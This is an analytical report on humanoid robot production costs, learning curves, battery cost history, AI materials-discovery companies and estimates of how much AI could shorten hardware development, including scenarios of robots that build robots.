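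Parts and materials made up 82 per cent of Unitree's production costs in 2025, labour 8 per cent and factory overheads 10 per cent. Combining these shares with McKinsey's estimates for actuators and batteries gives a rough breakdown of the average humanoid:

| Item | Cost (yuan) | Share of production cost |
|---|---|---|
| Actuators | 20,000–30,000 | 33–49% |
| Battery | 2,500–5,000 | 4–8% |
| Other parts and materials | 15,000–28,000 | 24–45% |
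| Labour | 5,000 | 8% |
| Factory overheads | 6,300 | 10% |

Analysts at China Post Securities took apart a Unitree G1 robot and priced its parts at 41,600 yuan, about half the robot's starting price. Wallstreetcn's *Hardcore Teardown of Unitree G1 Robot* (2026) reports that the core hardware was made up of mature components from established supply chains.

### Wright's law

Wright's law is the observation that the cost of many products falls by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. That percentage is the learning rate, L. After d doublings,

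new cost = old cost × (1 − L)ᵈ

For lithium-ion cells, Frith and colleagues put the learning rate at 25 per cent, measured on prices.

Going from 16,000 humanoids to 500,000 is a 31-fold increase, or just under five doublings. A learning rate of 25 per cent would cut the cost of each robot by 76 per cent, and a rate of 15 per cent would cut it by 55 per cent. Unitree's average production cost of 61,300 yuan would fall to about 15,000 yuan at the higher rate or 27,000 yuan at the lower one.

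These figures are for annual output, but Wright's law depends on the total number of robots ever built. Humanoid production has roughly quadrupled each year, so makers had built about 21,000 by the end of 2025, including 16,000 that year. If annual output then doubled every year to reach 512,000 in 2030, the total would be about a million. That is 5.6 doublings of the cumulative total, which would cut costs by 80 per cent at a 25 per cent learning rate.

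Costs would fall more slowly once annual production stopped growing. If makers kept building 500,000 robots a year, the total number built would take two years to double from one million, then four years to double again, then eight. Since each doubling cuts costs by 25 per cent, each further saving of that size would take twice as long as the last.

The example also assumes that every part gets cheaper as robot production grows, but humanoid makers buy cells, cameras and aluminium from industries that already make them in enormous quantities. Half a million humanoids with 2 kWh packs would need about 0.05 per cent of the 2 billion kWh of batteries that factories produce each year, which would hardly affect the price of cells. If such parts made up 30 per cent of a robot's cost and got no cheaper, the saving after five doublings would be 53 per cent instead of 76 per cent.

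Sales of Unitree's quadrupeds allow a rough estimate of a real learning rate. The company sold 2,403 of them in 2022, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone*. Counting from the start of that year, cumulative sales grew from about 5,500 at the end of 2023 to 35,700 at the end of 2025. Production cost fell by 39 per cent over those 2.7 doublings, or about 17 per cent per doubling. Including robots sold before 2022 would mean fewer doublings and a somewhat higher rate. The estimate is uncertain because it uses only two years of data from one company, whose models changed during that time.

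A learning curve also does not show what caused the savings. Suppose output doubles every year and costs fall by 17 per cent a year. Growing production may have cut the costs, or researchers may have cut them at that rate regardless of how many robots the factory built. The records would look the same either way unless production growth sped up or slowed down. Lower costs can also increase production, because cheaper robots sell better.

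### What made batteries cheaper

Ziegler, Song and Trancik (2021), in *Determinants of lithium-ion battery technology cost decline*, call such curves "black boxes". They instead wrote an equation for the cost of a cell in terms of its materials, their prices, the share wasted in production and the size of the plant. They filled it in for two periods, 1995–2000 and 2010–2015, and calculated how much each change had contributed to the fall in cost. To keep the costs comparable, they looked only at small cylindrical cells of one size. The cost of these cells fell from about $810 to $210 per kWh, in 2018 dollars.

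| What changed | Share of the fall in cost |
|---|---|
| Cells of the same size held more charge | 38% |
| Cells used more of the charge they held | 9.5% |
| Materials became cheaper | 39% |
| Plants became larger | 7.6% |
| Other factory costs fell | 6.3% |
| Factories wasted less | 2% |
| Electrode foils became larger | −2.5% |

They also grouped the same savings by cause. Research and development accounted for 54 per cent, economies of scale for 30, learning by doing for 2, and other or mixed causes for 14. Chemistry and materials science made up more than 90 per cent of the research and development share, or about half of the total savings.

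New materials, and not just scale, therefore made lithium-ion cells cheaper in this period. Better materials helped to raise the charge in the positive electrode from 1.7 to 3.1 ampere-hours, which spread the cost of the can, the separator and factory time over almost twice as much energy. They also replaced expensive ingredients. Frith and colleagues estimated that, at January 2022 prices, the raw materials cost $135 per kWh for a cobalt-rich electrode and $54 per kWh for a nickel-rich one.

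The split between research and scale depends partly on definitions. Ziegler and colleagues count work on pilot lines as research and only routine factory work as learning by doing, which helps explain why learning by doing comes to just 2 per cent. The price of electrode material fell for several reasons, so they divided that saving equally between research, scale and other causes. Research was nearly always the largest contributor when they tried other divisions. Their data end in 2015, and scale may have mattered more since then, as it later did for solar panels.

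Battery prices can fall a lot without any new material. Average pack prices in BloombergNEF's survey were $139 per kWh in 2023, $115 in 2024 and $108 in 2025, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Li-ion battery pack prices fell 8% since last year* (2025). BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025) attributes the 2025 drop to excess factory capacity, competition and a shift to iron-phosphate cells, a chemistry that dates from the 1990s.

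The average price of a lithium-ion battery pack rose by 5 per cent in 2026, to $117 per kWh from an inflation-adjusted $111 in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026). A learning curve alone would have predicted a fall, because cumulative production can only increase. According to Kothari's *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time*, American tariffs, Chinese tax changes and demand for grid storage pushed prices up. Packs cost $88 per kWh in China and $145 in North America. BloombergNEF expects prices to start falling again in 2027, according to Joule Post's *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (2026).

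A robot maker can almost ignore these price changes. The 2026 increase adds about $12 to a 2 kWh pack, and even the price gap between China and North America is only $114 per pack.

### How fast production could grow

Savings from scale depend on how quickly companies can build more robots. Denain and Rivière, of the research group Epoch AI, estimated this in April 2026. They began with current output and its recent growth, then asked what might happen if robots became useful enough to cause a huge surge in demand at the end of 2027.

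| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time | Clearly or probably achievable annual rate by end of 2030 | More ambitious rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
| Quadrupeds | 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years | – | – |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years | – | – |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |

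They consider the humanoid growth rate unreliable because it starts from a tiny base and most customers buy humanoids for research or marketing. The quadruped trend is steadier, but the total of 81,000 may be too high. Denain and Rivière put Unitree's share of the world market at about 40 per cent, yet its 23,037 sales in 2025 would be only 28 per cent of that total.

**Wartime production.** The table shows annual growth before and after several earlier shocks, as evidence of how quickly factories respond to a surge in demand. The last column divides growth after the shock by growth before it.

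| Product | Annual growth before | Annual growth after | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 times | 4.47 times | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 times | 1.91 times | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 times | 4.65 times | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 times | 1.32 times | 1.2 |
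| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 times | 1.7 times | 1.7 |

Denain and Rivière use a range of 1.4 to 2.2, which excludes the rubber and the drones. Three years of growth at these rates would give 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. Their forecast is lower because they also considered how much factories and suppliers could deliver.

**Factories.** Chinese companies usually take 10 to 12 months to build a new robot plant, though six to nine would be possible with unlimited money. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. A new plant takes Western companies two years or more, but they can instead convert a car factory, which takes six to ten months in the United States. Building 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, with some 40,000 workers to build them and 40,000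 to 120,000 people to run them.

The estimated number of plants depends on an optimistic figure for output per square foot, based on the American company Agility's factory. Agility aims to build 10,000 humanoids a year there. Denain and Rivière assume it will reach 60 per cent of that target, but it now builds only 150 to 500 a year. Car plants achieve similar output per square foot, so the assumption is reasonable for a mature factory.

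Suppliers make about 3 million planetary reducers and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year. A humanoid in the study needs six planetary and four cycloidal reducers, so current production of either type would be enough for only about 500,000 robots a year, even if no other industry bought any. More dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers per robot, which would lower the limit to about 170,000. Current production of roller screws would be enough for 1.5 million humanoids a year, and current production of servo motors would be enough for 4.5 million.

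Suppliers can expand because reducers need accurate machining but no clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 under current plans, and think it could grow 10- to 30-fold in a surge. There is little sign of a shortage yet. Leaderdrive, a Chinese maker of strain-wave reducers, increased its revenue by 47 per cent in 2025, while its gross margin fell slightly to 36.9 per cent (绿的谐波, 2026). In a shortage, it could have raised prices, and its margin would probably have grown.

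All these estimates assume that human engineers, managers and workers run the expansion, and leave out robots that build other robots. Very capable AI could plan factories and solve production problems faster, which would make the forecasts too low. The estimates also assume almost unlimited demand, which doesn't exist yet. Yicai's *Chinese Robot Makers Soar as Unitree Closes In on USD619 Million IPO* (2026) reports that Unitree's growth slowed in the first quarter of 2026 and its net income fell by 53 per cent. A shortage of magnets could also limit production outside China if Beijing refused export licences.

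### Where a new material would still cut cost

A cheaper battery material would save little, because the battery accounts for at most 8 per cent of the average humanoid's production cost. A lighter one could save more by allowing smaller motors. In the earlier example of a 70 kg robot, cells of 400 Wh/kg would make a 2 kWh pack 3 kg lighter. If each kilogram removed from the pack allowed another to be removed elsewhere, the robot would be 6 kg, or 9 per cent, lighter. If actuator costs also fell by 9 per cent, that would save roughly $250 to $380 on Unitree's average humanoid, and more on a larger one. This is less than the extra $400 to $800 that solid-state cells might cost, so makers will probably buy them for longer running time before they do so to save money.

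Actuators offer larger savings. Much of the cost of their precision gear reducers probably comes from cutting and grinding, so a stronger steel that needs the same machining would save little. An alloy or plastic that a factory could mould accurately would save machine time and ease the tightest part of the supply chain.

The largest saving may come from parts that last longer. A $24,500 robot that wears out after 5,000 hours costs its owner $4.90 per hour of work, before electricity and repairs. A tougher gear steel or a better coating that extended its life to 10,000 hours would cut that to $2.45. To save as much through scale alone, makers would have to halve the robot's price. That would take about 2.4 doublings of cumulative production at a learning rate of 25 per cent, and more than four at 15 per cent. The saving from longer-lasting parts would be smaller if the owner could cheaply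 replace the worn joints and keep the rest of the robot.

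## Judging the promises of autonomous science companies

The best-funded companies that use AI to discover materials work mainly on superconductors, computer chips, drugs and water treatment. Few of them mention robot parts, and they have made few promises with dates. But investors have put at least $1.6 billion into five of them since 2024, so their announcements will influence how soon people expect better batteries and magnets.

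### What the organisations are trying to make

Most of the figures below for Periodic Labs, Lila Sciences and Radical AI come from Contrary Research, which is part of a venture capital firm. CuspAI's total includes a $450 million round in July 2026, which Dina (2026) describes in *CuspAI signs up Nvidia and Meta for AI materials push*. Tech Times' *Orbital Industries Raises $50M to Use AI for Discovering Exotic New Materials* (2026) covers a company that appears to be the former Orbital Materials.

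| Organisation | Main targets | Laboratory | Funding | Business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic Labs | high-temperature superconductors | robotic powder laboratory in California | $300 million | AI models for manufacturers |
| Lila Sciences | drugs, chemicals, materials | its own robotic laboratories | about $550 million by late 2025 | research with partners |
| CuspAI | water filters, carbon capture, chips | 15 partner organisations | over $650 million | materials designed to order |
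| Orbital Industries | "exotic" materials | – | $50 million in its latest round | – |
| Radical AI | heat-resistant alloys | robotic laboratories in Brooklyn | $55 million | US Air Force contract |
| SES AI | battery electrolytes, lithium-metal cells | its own battery laboratories | listed on the stock market | cells and software |
| Google DeepMind | superconductors and other materials | automated laboratory planned in Britain | Google | its own research |
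| Genesis Mission | many sciences | US national laboratories | US government | public programme |

Laboratory capacity is hard to judge. Contrary Research, for example, describes Periodic's laboratory as high-throughput but doesn't say how many samples the lab makes in a day.

SES AI has the closest link to robots. In January 2025 it announced what it called an AI-enhanced cylindrical cell for humanoids and drones. CuspAI has an indirect link through Hyundai Motor Group, which has invested in it and also owns Boston Dynamics. But Fortune (2025) reports that their partnership is on "sustainable energy applications", which could include batteries or hydrogen fuel cells. imec's *CuspAI launches ‘AI Materials Foundry’ a global network to accelerate breakthrough discoveries* collects partners' statements, in which Hyundai mentions mobility but not robots, and other partners hope for better chips.

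Periodic's main goal is to find superconductors that work at higher temperatures, but these would help robots only if they worked near room temperature. The best superconductor its founders cite for ordinary pressure works only below about 135 kelvin, or −138 °C, so a robot would have to carry a refrigerator. A room-temperature superconductor could eliminate the heat in motor windings, but it would also have to carry large currents in a strong magnetic field and be easy to form into coils. Periodic's laboratory may be more useful to robotics if it turns to other materials, because chemists also make many magnets and solid electrolytes by mixing and baking powders, as the laboratory does.

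Radical AI's Air Force contract is for high-entropy alloys for hypersonic flight. These alloys, which combine several metals in similar amounts, have to withstand extreme heat, while a robot's leg mostly needs to be light, cheap and resistant to fatigue. Lila's newest partner, Amazon, has committed up to $100 million to a programme that will test coolants, fuels, packaging and quantum materials, according to Newsroom America. A better coolant might help a liquid-cooled robot.

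The Genesis Mission, which the US government launched in November 2025, covers much more than materials. Chemical Online's *Caltech Joins The Genesis Mission* (2026) describes two of its first projects, on a new kind of chemical refinery and on microorganisms. The Department of Energy, which runs the programme, is also doing battery research. Its SLAC laboratory leads a project to build AI-run laboratories, and AZoM's *Agentic Frameworks Automate Battery Sample Imaging From Acquisition to Analysis* (2026) gives imaging battery samples as an application.

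### Promises with dates, and goals without them

| Organisation | Promise | Due | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SES AI | mass-produce lithium-metal cells for cars | 2025 | missed; it had reached B-samples |
| Google DeepMind | open an automated laboratory in Britain | 2026 | unclear |
| CuspAI | go from a customer's request to a new material in one to two months | September 2027 | not yet due |
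| Genesis Mission | double the productivity of American science | about 2035 | not yet due |

How ambitious CuspAI's promise is depends on what counts as a new material. Chad Edwards, its chief executive, told Fortune in September 2025 that the company had already shown it could go from a customer's request to a completely new material within six months, a process that might normally take a decade. He thought the company might cut this to one or two months within two years. If a computed design counts, that isn't very ambitious, since the Microsoft search for solid electrolytes took less than 80 hours of computing. Taking only two months to make a new material and show that it meets a customer's needs would be remarkable.

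The Genesis Mission's promise will be hard to check even in 2035, because there is no agreed way to measure scientific productivity. A laboratory could double its output of papers or samples without producing twice as many useful discoveries.

The other organisations have goals but no clear deadlines. Periodic wants a high-temperature superconductor and accepts that this is a distant goal. MIT DMSE's *AI-driven labs aim to accelerate materials discovery* (2025), a summary of a magazine article, says companies such as Lila could shorten discovery from decades to a few years or less. Sovereign AI (2026), a British government fund that invested in CuspAI, hopes to "compress decades of scientific progress into years". Forecasters shouldn't treat any of these goals as delivery dates, and can't count them as missed deadlines.

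### How far the results have got

| Furthest stage reached | Result |
|---|---|
| Computed | Google DeepMind's 381,000 GNoME crystals; about 20 CuspAI designs for water filters |
| Made | thin films at Lila, awaiting tests in late 2025 |
| Measured | X-ray data from Periodic's laboratory, but no announced new material |
| Reproduced outside | no new material known |
| Sampled by a customer | SES AI's lithium-metal cells for cars |
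| Sold | Periodic's AI services to chip companies, but no new material known |

SES AI's car cells are the furthest along of the physical products, but it is unclear how much AI contributed to them.

Periodic's sales are evidence that chip companies want help with research, but weak evidence that Periodic can discover a material, because customers may be paying for faster data analysis. Its valuation is even weaker evidence. In March 2026, Periodic was reportedly in talks to raise money at a valuation of $7 billion, up from $1.3 billion six months earlier. Contrary Research attributes the increase to early sales rather than a scientific breakthrough. Schrödinger, an established maker of chemistry simulation software with annual revenue of $256 million, was worth only $1.1 billion in June.

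### Why the founders want their own laboratories

Periodic's founders are Liam Fedus, who helped create ChatGPT, and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who led the work on GNoME. They argue that AI needs experiments to become good at materials science. Fedus makes much of this argument in an interview covered by a Chinese news article, 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026).

AI improved quickly at programming partly because a computer can run a program and check whether it works. Proof-checking software does the same for mathematics. A model can therefore make millions of attempts and learn from each result without waiting for a person. No software can check in this way whether an alloy will crack when hot or a compound will superconduct. Fedus says that even a superintelligent system that had read everything could only think about the possibilities until somebody ran an experiment.

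The founders think existing data can't fill the gap. Two groups that do the same experiment may get different results, and papers often leave out details that affect the outcome. Published values for formation enthalpy, the energy change when elements combine into a compound, are so inconsistent that a model trained on them can't reliably predict the next compound. Most importantly, scientists rarely publish failures.

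Suppose chemists try a recipe 100 times at 800 °C and 900 times at 1,000 °C, and it works 90 times at each temperature. The success rates are 90 and 10 per cent. If the chemists publish only the successes, the published data contain 90 good results at each temperature, and a model trained on them could not learn that the recipe works more reliably at 800 °C. The data would show the difference if the laboratory recorded every attempt.

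Periodic therefore plans to use experimental results as the reward in reinforcement learning. A model reads earlier research, runs simulations and proposes a material. Robots make and measure it, and the model learns from the result, whether good or bad. The team also records the hypothesis behind each experiment and how it was done, because measurements without that context are of little use to a model. It tried having scientists wear cameras, which they disliked, and switched to voice notes and uploaded notebooks.

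There is good evidence that failed experiments are useful. When Hong and colleagues' first recommended electrolytes did badly in complete cells, their software learned from the results and chose much better ones in the next round. In *Investing in Periodic Labs*, Midha (2025) claimed more broadly, on behalf of the company's lead investor, that AI models were "still terrible at physics, chemistry" and related fields. Models have improved greatly since then, but better reasoning can't replace missing measurements.

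CuspAI relies instead on partners' laboratories and has bought exclusive rights to train AI on two major databases of crystal structures, according to the company's announcement in North American Clean Energy, *CuspAI Launches ‘AI Materials Foundry’ a Global Network to Accelerate Breakthrough Discoveries*. These databases are large and well curated, but they record crystals that chemists managed to make, so CuspAI will need its partners to report their failed attempts. Edwards says CuspAI's models take account of how a material could be made. This is hard for general-purpose models. In Discovered Materials' test, all seven found materials by computer, but only one of those materials had a plausible recipe.

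### Doubts about learning from experiments

Much of the criticism from outside scientists is about work that predates these companies. Cheetham and Seshadri found little evidence that GNoME's crystals were new, credible and useful. Periodic is partly a response to that criticism, since its founders want to close the gap between predicting a material and making it.

But experiments can mislead a model too. Making and measuring a material may not give the "unambiguous verdict" on a hypothesis that Contrary Research writes it could, because software that reads X-ray data can mistake a known, disordered compound for a new one, as critics of the A-Lab pointed out. A model trained on that mistake would be rewarded for a failure and would learn to repeat it.

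Periodic has begun to work on this step. In September 2026 it released Periodic Neon, a model with about a trillion parameters that interprets X-ray patterns. The company trained it partly on data from its own laboratory. Neon beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a test that Periodic designed. A more convincing test for a materials buyer would use disordered compounds that outside chemists had already identified by other methods.

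Periodic's founders also acknowledge that they don't know how well learning will transfer between fields. Data on superconductors might help a model predict how magnets behave, since chemists can make and measure both in similar ways. The same data seem less likely to help it predict how a gear wears or how a lithium-metal cell ages.

Slow experiments are a further problem for robot parts. A laboratory that can make a powder and measure its conductivity in a day could complete 365 rounds of learning in a year. If each round requires running a battery cell through 1,000 two-hour cycles, the laboratory can complete only four a year. Periodic's approach is therefore much better suited to improving conductivity or magnetisation than cycle life, unless early measurements can reliably predict the final result.

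For quick experiments, interpreting the results can become the bottleneck instead. Fedus says that even Periodic's small first laboratory soon produced more data than its scientists could understand, and they asked for help. AI can speed up interpretation directly, so such a laboratory could improve considerably without more robots.

### Six questions for an announcement

1. Has anyone made the material, and how much of it?
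2. Who measured it, and has an outside laboratory repeated the result?
3. Who checked that it was new?
4. Where do the two times in a claimed speed-up start and end?
5. Which requirements of the finished product remain untested, especially life and cost?
6. Has a customer tested or bought the material itself?

CuspAI's project with Kemira, a Finnish chemicals company, is a good case to try them on. The partners wanted to remove PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial pollutants, from water. They searched for metal-organic frameworks, porous crystals in which carbon-based molecules link metal atoms. Water Online's *New AI-Designed Materials Show Promising Potential To Remove 'Forever Chemicals'* (2026), which carries Kemira's announcement, says that within six months the partners explored about 300 trillion possible structures, produced more than 5,000 designs and chose about 20 for further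 development.

The announcement doesn't mention anyone making or measuring a sample. CuspAI later called the 20 candidates "validated" but said in the same sentence that they still needed "further testing and validation", so "validated" probably refers to calculations. Both companies call the designs new, but neither says who checked that they are.

The 300 trillion figure is also less impressive than it sounds. At about nine seconds of machine time per candidate, as in the Microsoft search, checking them all would have taken about 170 million machines six months. The software must have used a much faster filter or examined only a small part of the range. Both are sensible ways to search, but they don't rule out better materials elsewhere.

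When CuspAI and Kemira began their partnership, Business Weekly's *CuspAI and Kemira join forces in AI-driven materials innovation* reported their view that AI could cut materials discovery from as much as a decade to as little as six months. They produced a list of designs within six months. If the decade includes making and testing materials, the two periods cover different work and can't be compared directly.

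The project does better on the last two questions. Kemira asked for materials that would be stable in water, affordable and possible to make, although only experiments can confirm that the designs meet these requirements. Kemira also knows the water-treatment market and is taking the candidates into further development, which is better evidence of their promise than CuspAI's word alone. As far as the announcements show, no customer had yet tested a sample. In July 2026, Edwards told Axios (2026) that turning a virtual design into a physical product was CuspAI's hardest challenge.

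## Estimating how much AI shortens the whole path

Suppose a new battery cell takes 13 years to get from first idea to mass production. If AI made discovery instant, the cell would still take 10 years. If AI also sped up every later stage by a plausible amount, it would take about five and a half years. Getting below two years would require a product that is easier to develop as well as better AI.

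### From stage speed-ups to an overall speed-up

Each stage takes a share, s, of the total time, and AI makes that stage k times as fast. Then

overall speed-up = 1 / (s₁/k₁ + s₂/k₂ + … + sₙ/kₙ)

This is a version of Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate how much a faster component speeds up a whole machine. Duraisamy (*AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, 2025) applies the law to research and guesses that AI could help with perhaps 30 per cent of what slows down commercial aviation. Even if that part became instant, progress would be about 1.4 times as fast (1/0.7).

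The table does the same for the new cell. The stage lengths and speed-ups are assumptions, though the 13-year total is within the 10 to 20 years that new materials have usually taken.

| Stage | Years now | Assumed speed-up | Years with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 3 | 20 | 0.15 |
| Development | 3 | 5 | 0.6 |
| Tests and approval | 4 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Factory | 3 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Whole path | 13 | 2.4 | 5.4 |

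Tests and the factory take up just over half of the path now and 86 per cent of it with AI. Doubling each speed-up in turn shows that further progress matters most in those two stages.

| Change to the assumptions | Effect | New length (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery 40 times as fast | saves 4 weeks | 5.3 |
| Development 10 times as fast | saves 4 months | 5.1 |
| Factory 3 times as fast | saves 12 months | 4.4 |
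| Tests and approval 3 times as fast | saves 16 months | 4.1 |
| Tests and factory no faster than now | adds 28 months | 7.8 |

If AI made discovery five hundred times faster instead of five times faster, the whole path would be only about seven months shorter. It is therefore more useful for a forecaster to work on estimating how long the tests and the factory will take.

So far the example assumes that the first cell passes its tests. Suppose instead that half of all cells fail and send the team back to development. The average path then includes a second round of development and tests, and takes 20 years now or 8.7 with the four speed-ups. If AI also chose designs well enough that four in five passed, the average would fall to 6.2 years, even though no test would be quicker. AI may help the slow stages most by improving the choice of what to test.

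### An additive and a motor

Factories can put an electrolyte additive into the cells they already make, using their existing machines. A redesigned motor uses steel, copper and magnets that are already on sale. The table gives the assumed years for each stage, with the assumed speed-up in brackets.

| Part | Discovery or design | Development | Tests and approval | Factory | Total now | Total with AI | Overall speed-up |
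|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cell | 3 (20) | 3 (5) | 4 (1.5) | 3 (1.5) | 13 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| Additive | 1 (20) | 1 (5) | 2 (2) | 0.5 (1.5) | 4.5 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| Motor redesign | 0.5 (20) | 1 (1.5) | 0.5 (1.5) | 0.5 (1.5) | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

AI speeds up testing more for the additive than for the new cell because lifetime predictions work best on cells that resemble known ones. It speeds up the motor's development less because a workshop needs weeks to make each prototype, however quickly software designs it.

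The motor is ready first, even though AI speeds up its development the least. Even without AI, it would take less than half as long as the new cell would take with AI. For a forecast covering the next few years, which part a company decides to improve matters more than how much AI speeds up the work.

### Five ways round the slow stages

AI can also help a company rearrange the path. The table applies five changes, one at a time, to the 5.4-year path for a new cell.

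| Change | Assumption | New length (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Run tests in parallel | saves one 18-month round of tests, before the speed-up | 4.4 |
| Predict life from early data | tests and approval 2.5 times as fast, not 1.5 | 4.4 |
| Choose what existing factories can make | factory stage of one year, before the speed-up | 4.1 |
| Overlap stages | factory work takes place entirely during the tests | 3.4 |
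| Accept more risk | tests and approval of one year, before the speed-up | 3.4 |

Testing several designs at once reduces the number of rounds. If each design has a 30 per cent chance of passing, a team that tests one at a time needs 3.3 rounds on average. A team that tests five at a time has an 83 per cent chance of success in each round and needs 1.2 rounds on average. But every team needs at least one round, and designs that share a hidden flaw will all fail together.

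For a new chemistry, early prediction can badly overestimate a cell's life, so a careful buyer will still want a full test of the final design.

A search can reject any material that existing factories couldn't make, which adds almost no work if the software applies the rule at the start. But the rule also excludes ceramic separators and other parts that need new machines, and some of those parts offer the largest gains.

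Building the factory during the tests saves two years but risks the cost of the plant. If the plant costs $1 billion, its machinery couldn't be reused, and the cell has a 30 per cent chance of failing, the expected loss is $300 million. A large company or a government might accept that. Even with this overlap, the path can't be shorter than the tests plus the work that has to come before them.

Buyers differ in how much risk they can accept. A maker of military drones might accept a 50-cycle test, because its drones can manage with a short cycle life. At two hours a cycle, this test takes about four days, compared with 83 days for 1,000 cycles. The maker could also skip several of the sample rounds that car makers demand. But a four-day test reveals little about how the batteries age in storage, which matters if the drones spend years in a depot.

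A government can also waive its own civilian standards. Regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and Amodei argues in *Machines of Loving Grace* that about two months would have been enough. Waiving a rule removes waiting and paperwork, but it doesn't reduce the risk of a battery cell catching fire in a barracks. Davidson and MacAskill discuss why authoritarian regimes might have a structural advantage in rapid industrial growth in their podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?* Freedom to ignore safety standards could be part of that advantage.

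Suppose a company combined three of these changes by using existing machines, preparing the factory during the tests and selling to a buyer who accepts more risk. Its path would take 7 years without AI, down from 13, and about 1.4 years with AI. AI would speed up this easier path fivefold, compared with 2.4-fold for the original cell, because discovery and development make up most of the easier path. If the buyers who accept more risk are mostly military, AI will shorten the path for military parts more than for civilian ones.

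### Biology as a model

Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, imagines millions of AI systems, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He predicts they would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes a similar claim about technology in general.

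Amodei's main premise is that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress in biology. A small number of people make these discoveries, often repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or expensive equipment. Many of the discoveries could have come sooner. Biologists had known about the bacterial system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize it could be used to edit genes.

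Amodei doesn't expect a century of progress in a single year, because experiments take time, many depend on earlier results, and some things can't be worked out by logic alone. He lists materials science among the fields limited by the speed of the physical world, but expects AI to get around many of these limits eventually, for example by inventing faster kinds of experiment.

Battery research partly fits the premise. A cleverer search might have found the simple idea of coating iron phosphate with carbon sooner. Solid-state cells fit less well, because their makers have mostly lacked knowledge that comes from running production machines.

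Amodei's tenfold figure also measures how many discoveries a field makes each year, while the formula above measures how long each discovery takes to reach customers. If ten times as many new battery cells entered development but each still took 5.4 years, robot makers would wait 5.4 years for the first and then have far more to choose from.

Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, put numbers on a similar argument. From 16 publications they collected 20 reported speed-ups, then chose values for two scenarios. Current AI makes both thinking and laboratory work twice as fast. Very advanced AI makes thinking 100 times as fast and laboratory work 25 times as fast. These values come from the upper range of published results and are not physical limits. The team also allowed for time that nothing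 can shorten:

total time = compressible time / speed-up + fixed time

Their example is a 36-month project with 24 months of thinking and 12 of laboratory work, including 3 months of fixed biological delays. The advanced scenario cuts the project to 3.6 months, a tenfold speed-up, and the fixed delays' share of the total rises from 8 per cent to 83 per cent. If AI sped up only the thinking, the project would take 12.2 months.

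Eight senior biomedical researchers reviewed the advanced scenario, and seven thought its speed-up for carrying out experiments was too high. There is good reason to doubt the figure, because one of the studies behind it measured how many experiments a robot could run, not how long each one took. The robot ran 688 chemistry experiments in eight days, about 40 times the manual rate, partly by handling 16 samples at once, so each experiment did not become 40 times shorter. Another study gives better support because it reports cutting the time needed to bake a material from between two and six hours to ten minutes.

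When the same method is applied to the new cell, the estimate depends heavily on the fixed time. If 2 of the 13 years were fixed and AI made the other 11 pass 25 times as fast, the path would take 2.4 years. If 4 years were fixed, it would take 4.4. The biomedical project also ends with a published paper, whereas a new cell still needs a factory after publication.

### Robots that build robots

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) is about making more robots, with or without better parts. It assumes that AI can do any thinking a top human expert can, and that robots can eventually do all physical work. At first, AI would direct human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold. Robots would then take over the work and build more robots.

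Forethought estimates how fast the number of robots could double with present physical technology in two ways:

1. American factories produce about half the value of their buildings and machines each year, so they could in principle reproduce themselves in two years. Better management by AI might bring this down to one year or less.
2. A $100,000 robot that did $240,000 of work a year would pay for itself in five months. The high cost of building new factories quickly raises the doubling time to between one and two years, and replacing expensive human thinking with AI brings it back to about one.

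Growth would then accelerate as robots became cheaper. Based on learning curves in other industries, Forethought expects the cost of a robot to halve and the growth rate to double after one to five doublings. Three doublings, the figure for the whole economy, would mean a learning rate of about 21 per cent. This is a reasonable guess because it falls between the rough 17 per cent for Unitree's quadrupeds and the 25 per cent for lithium-ion cells. Forethought also suggests that the number of robots might eventually double in days or weeks, but this is much more speculative because it relies on how fast fruit flies and rats multiply.

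In the online discussion of Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, one reader objected that a superintelligence would need fewer doublings because it would learn more from each robot it built. One of the writers replied that learning ten times as much per robot would be a one-time gain, equivalent to having already built ten times as many robots, or 3.3 extra doublings. At a learning rate of 21 per cent, the cost would drop by 54 per cent and then continue to fall by 21 per cent with each doubling.

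The reader thought the curve itself might get steeper. Modern engineers can build a rope bridge that works the first time, while earlier cultures might have needed a thousand failures. The difference becomes large after many doublings:

| Assumption | Fall in cost after ten doublings |
|---|---|
| Learning rate of 21% | 90% |
| The same, with a one-time tenfold gain in learning | 95% |
| Learning rate of 40% | 99.4% |

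The objection seems stronger for gears and frames than for new cells. Engineers can calculate the forces in a gear quite well before making it, but they often discover flaws in a ceramic separator only after trying to produce it in quantity.

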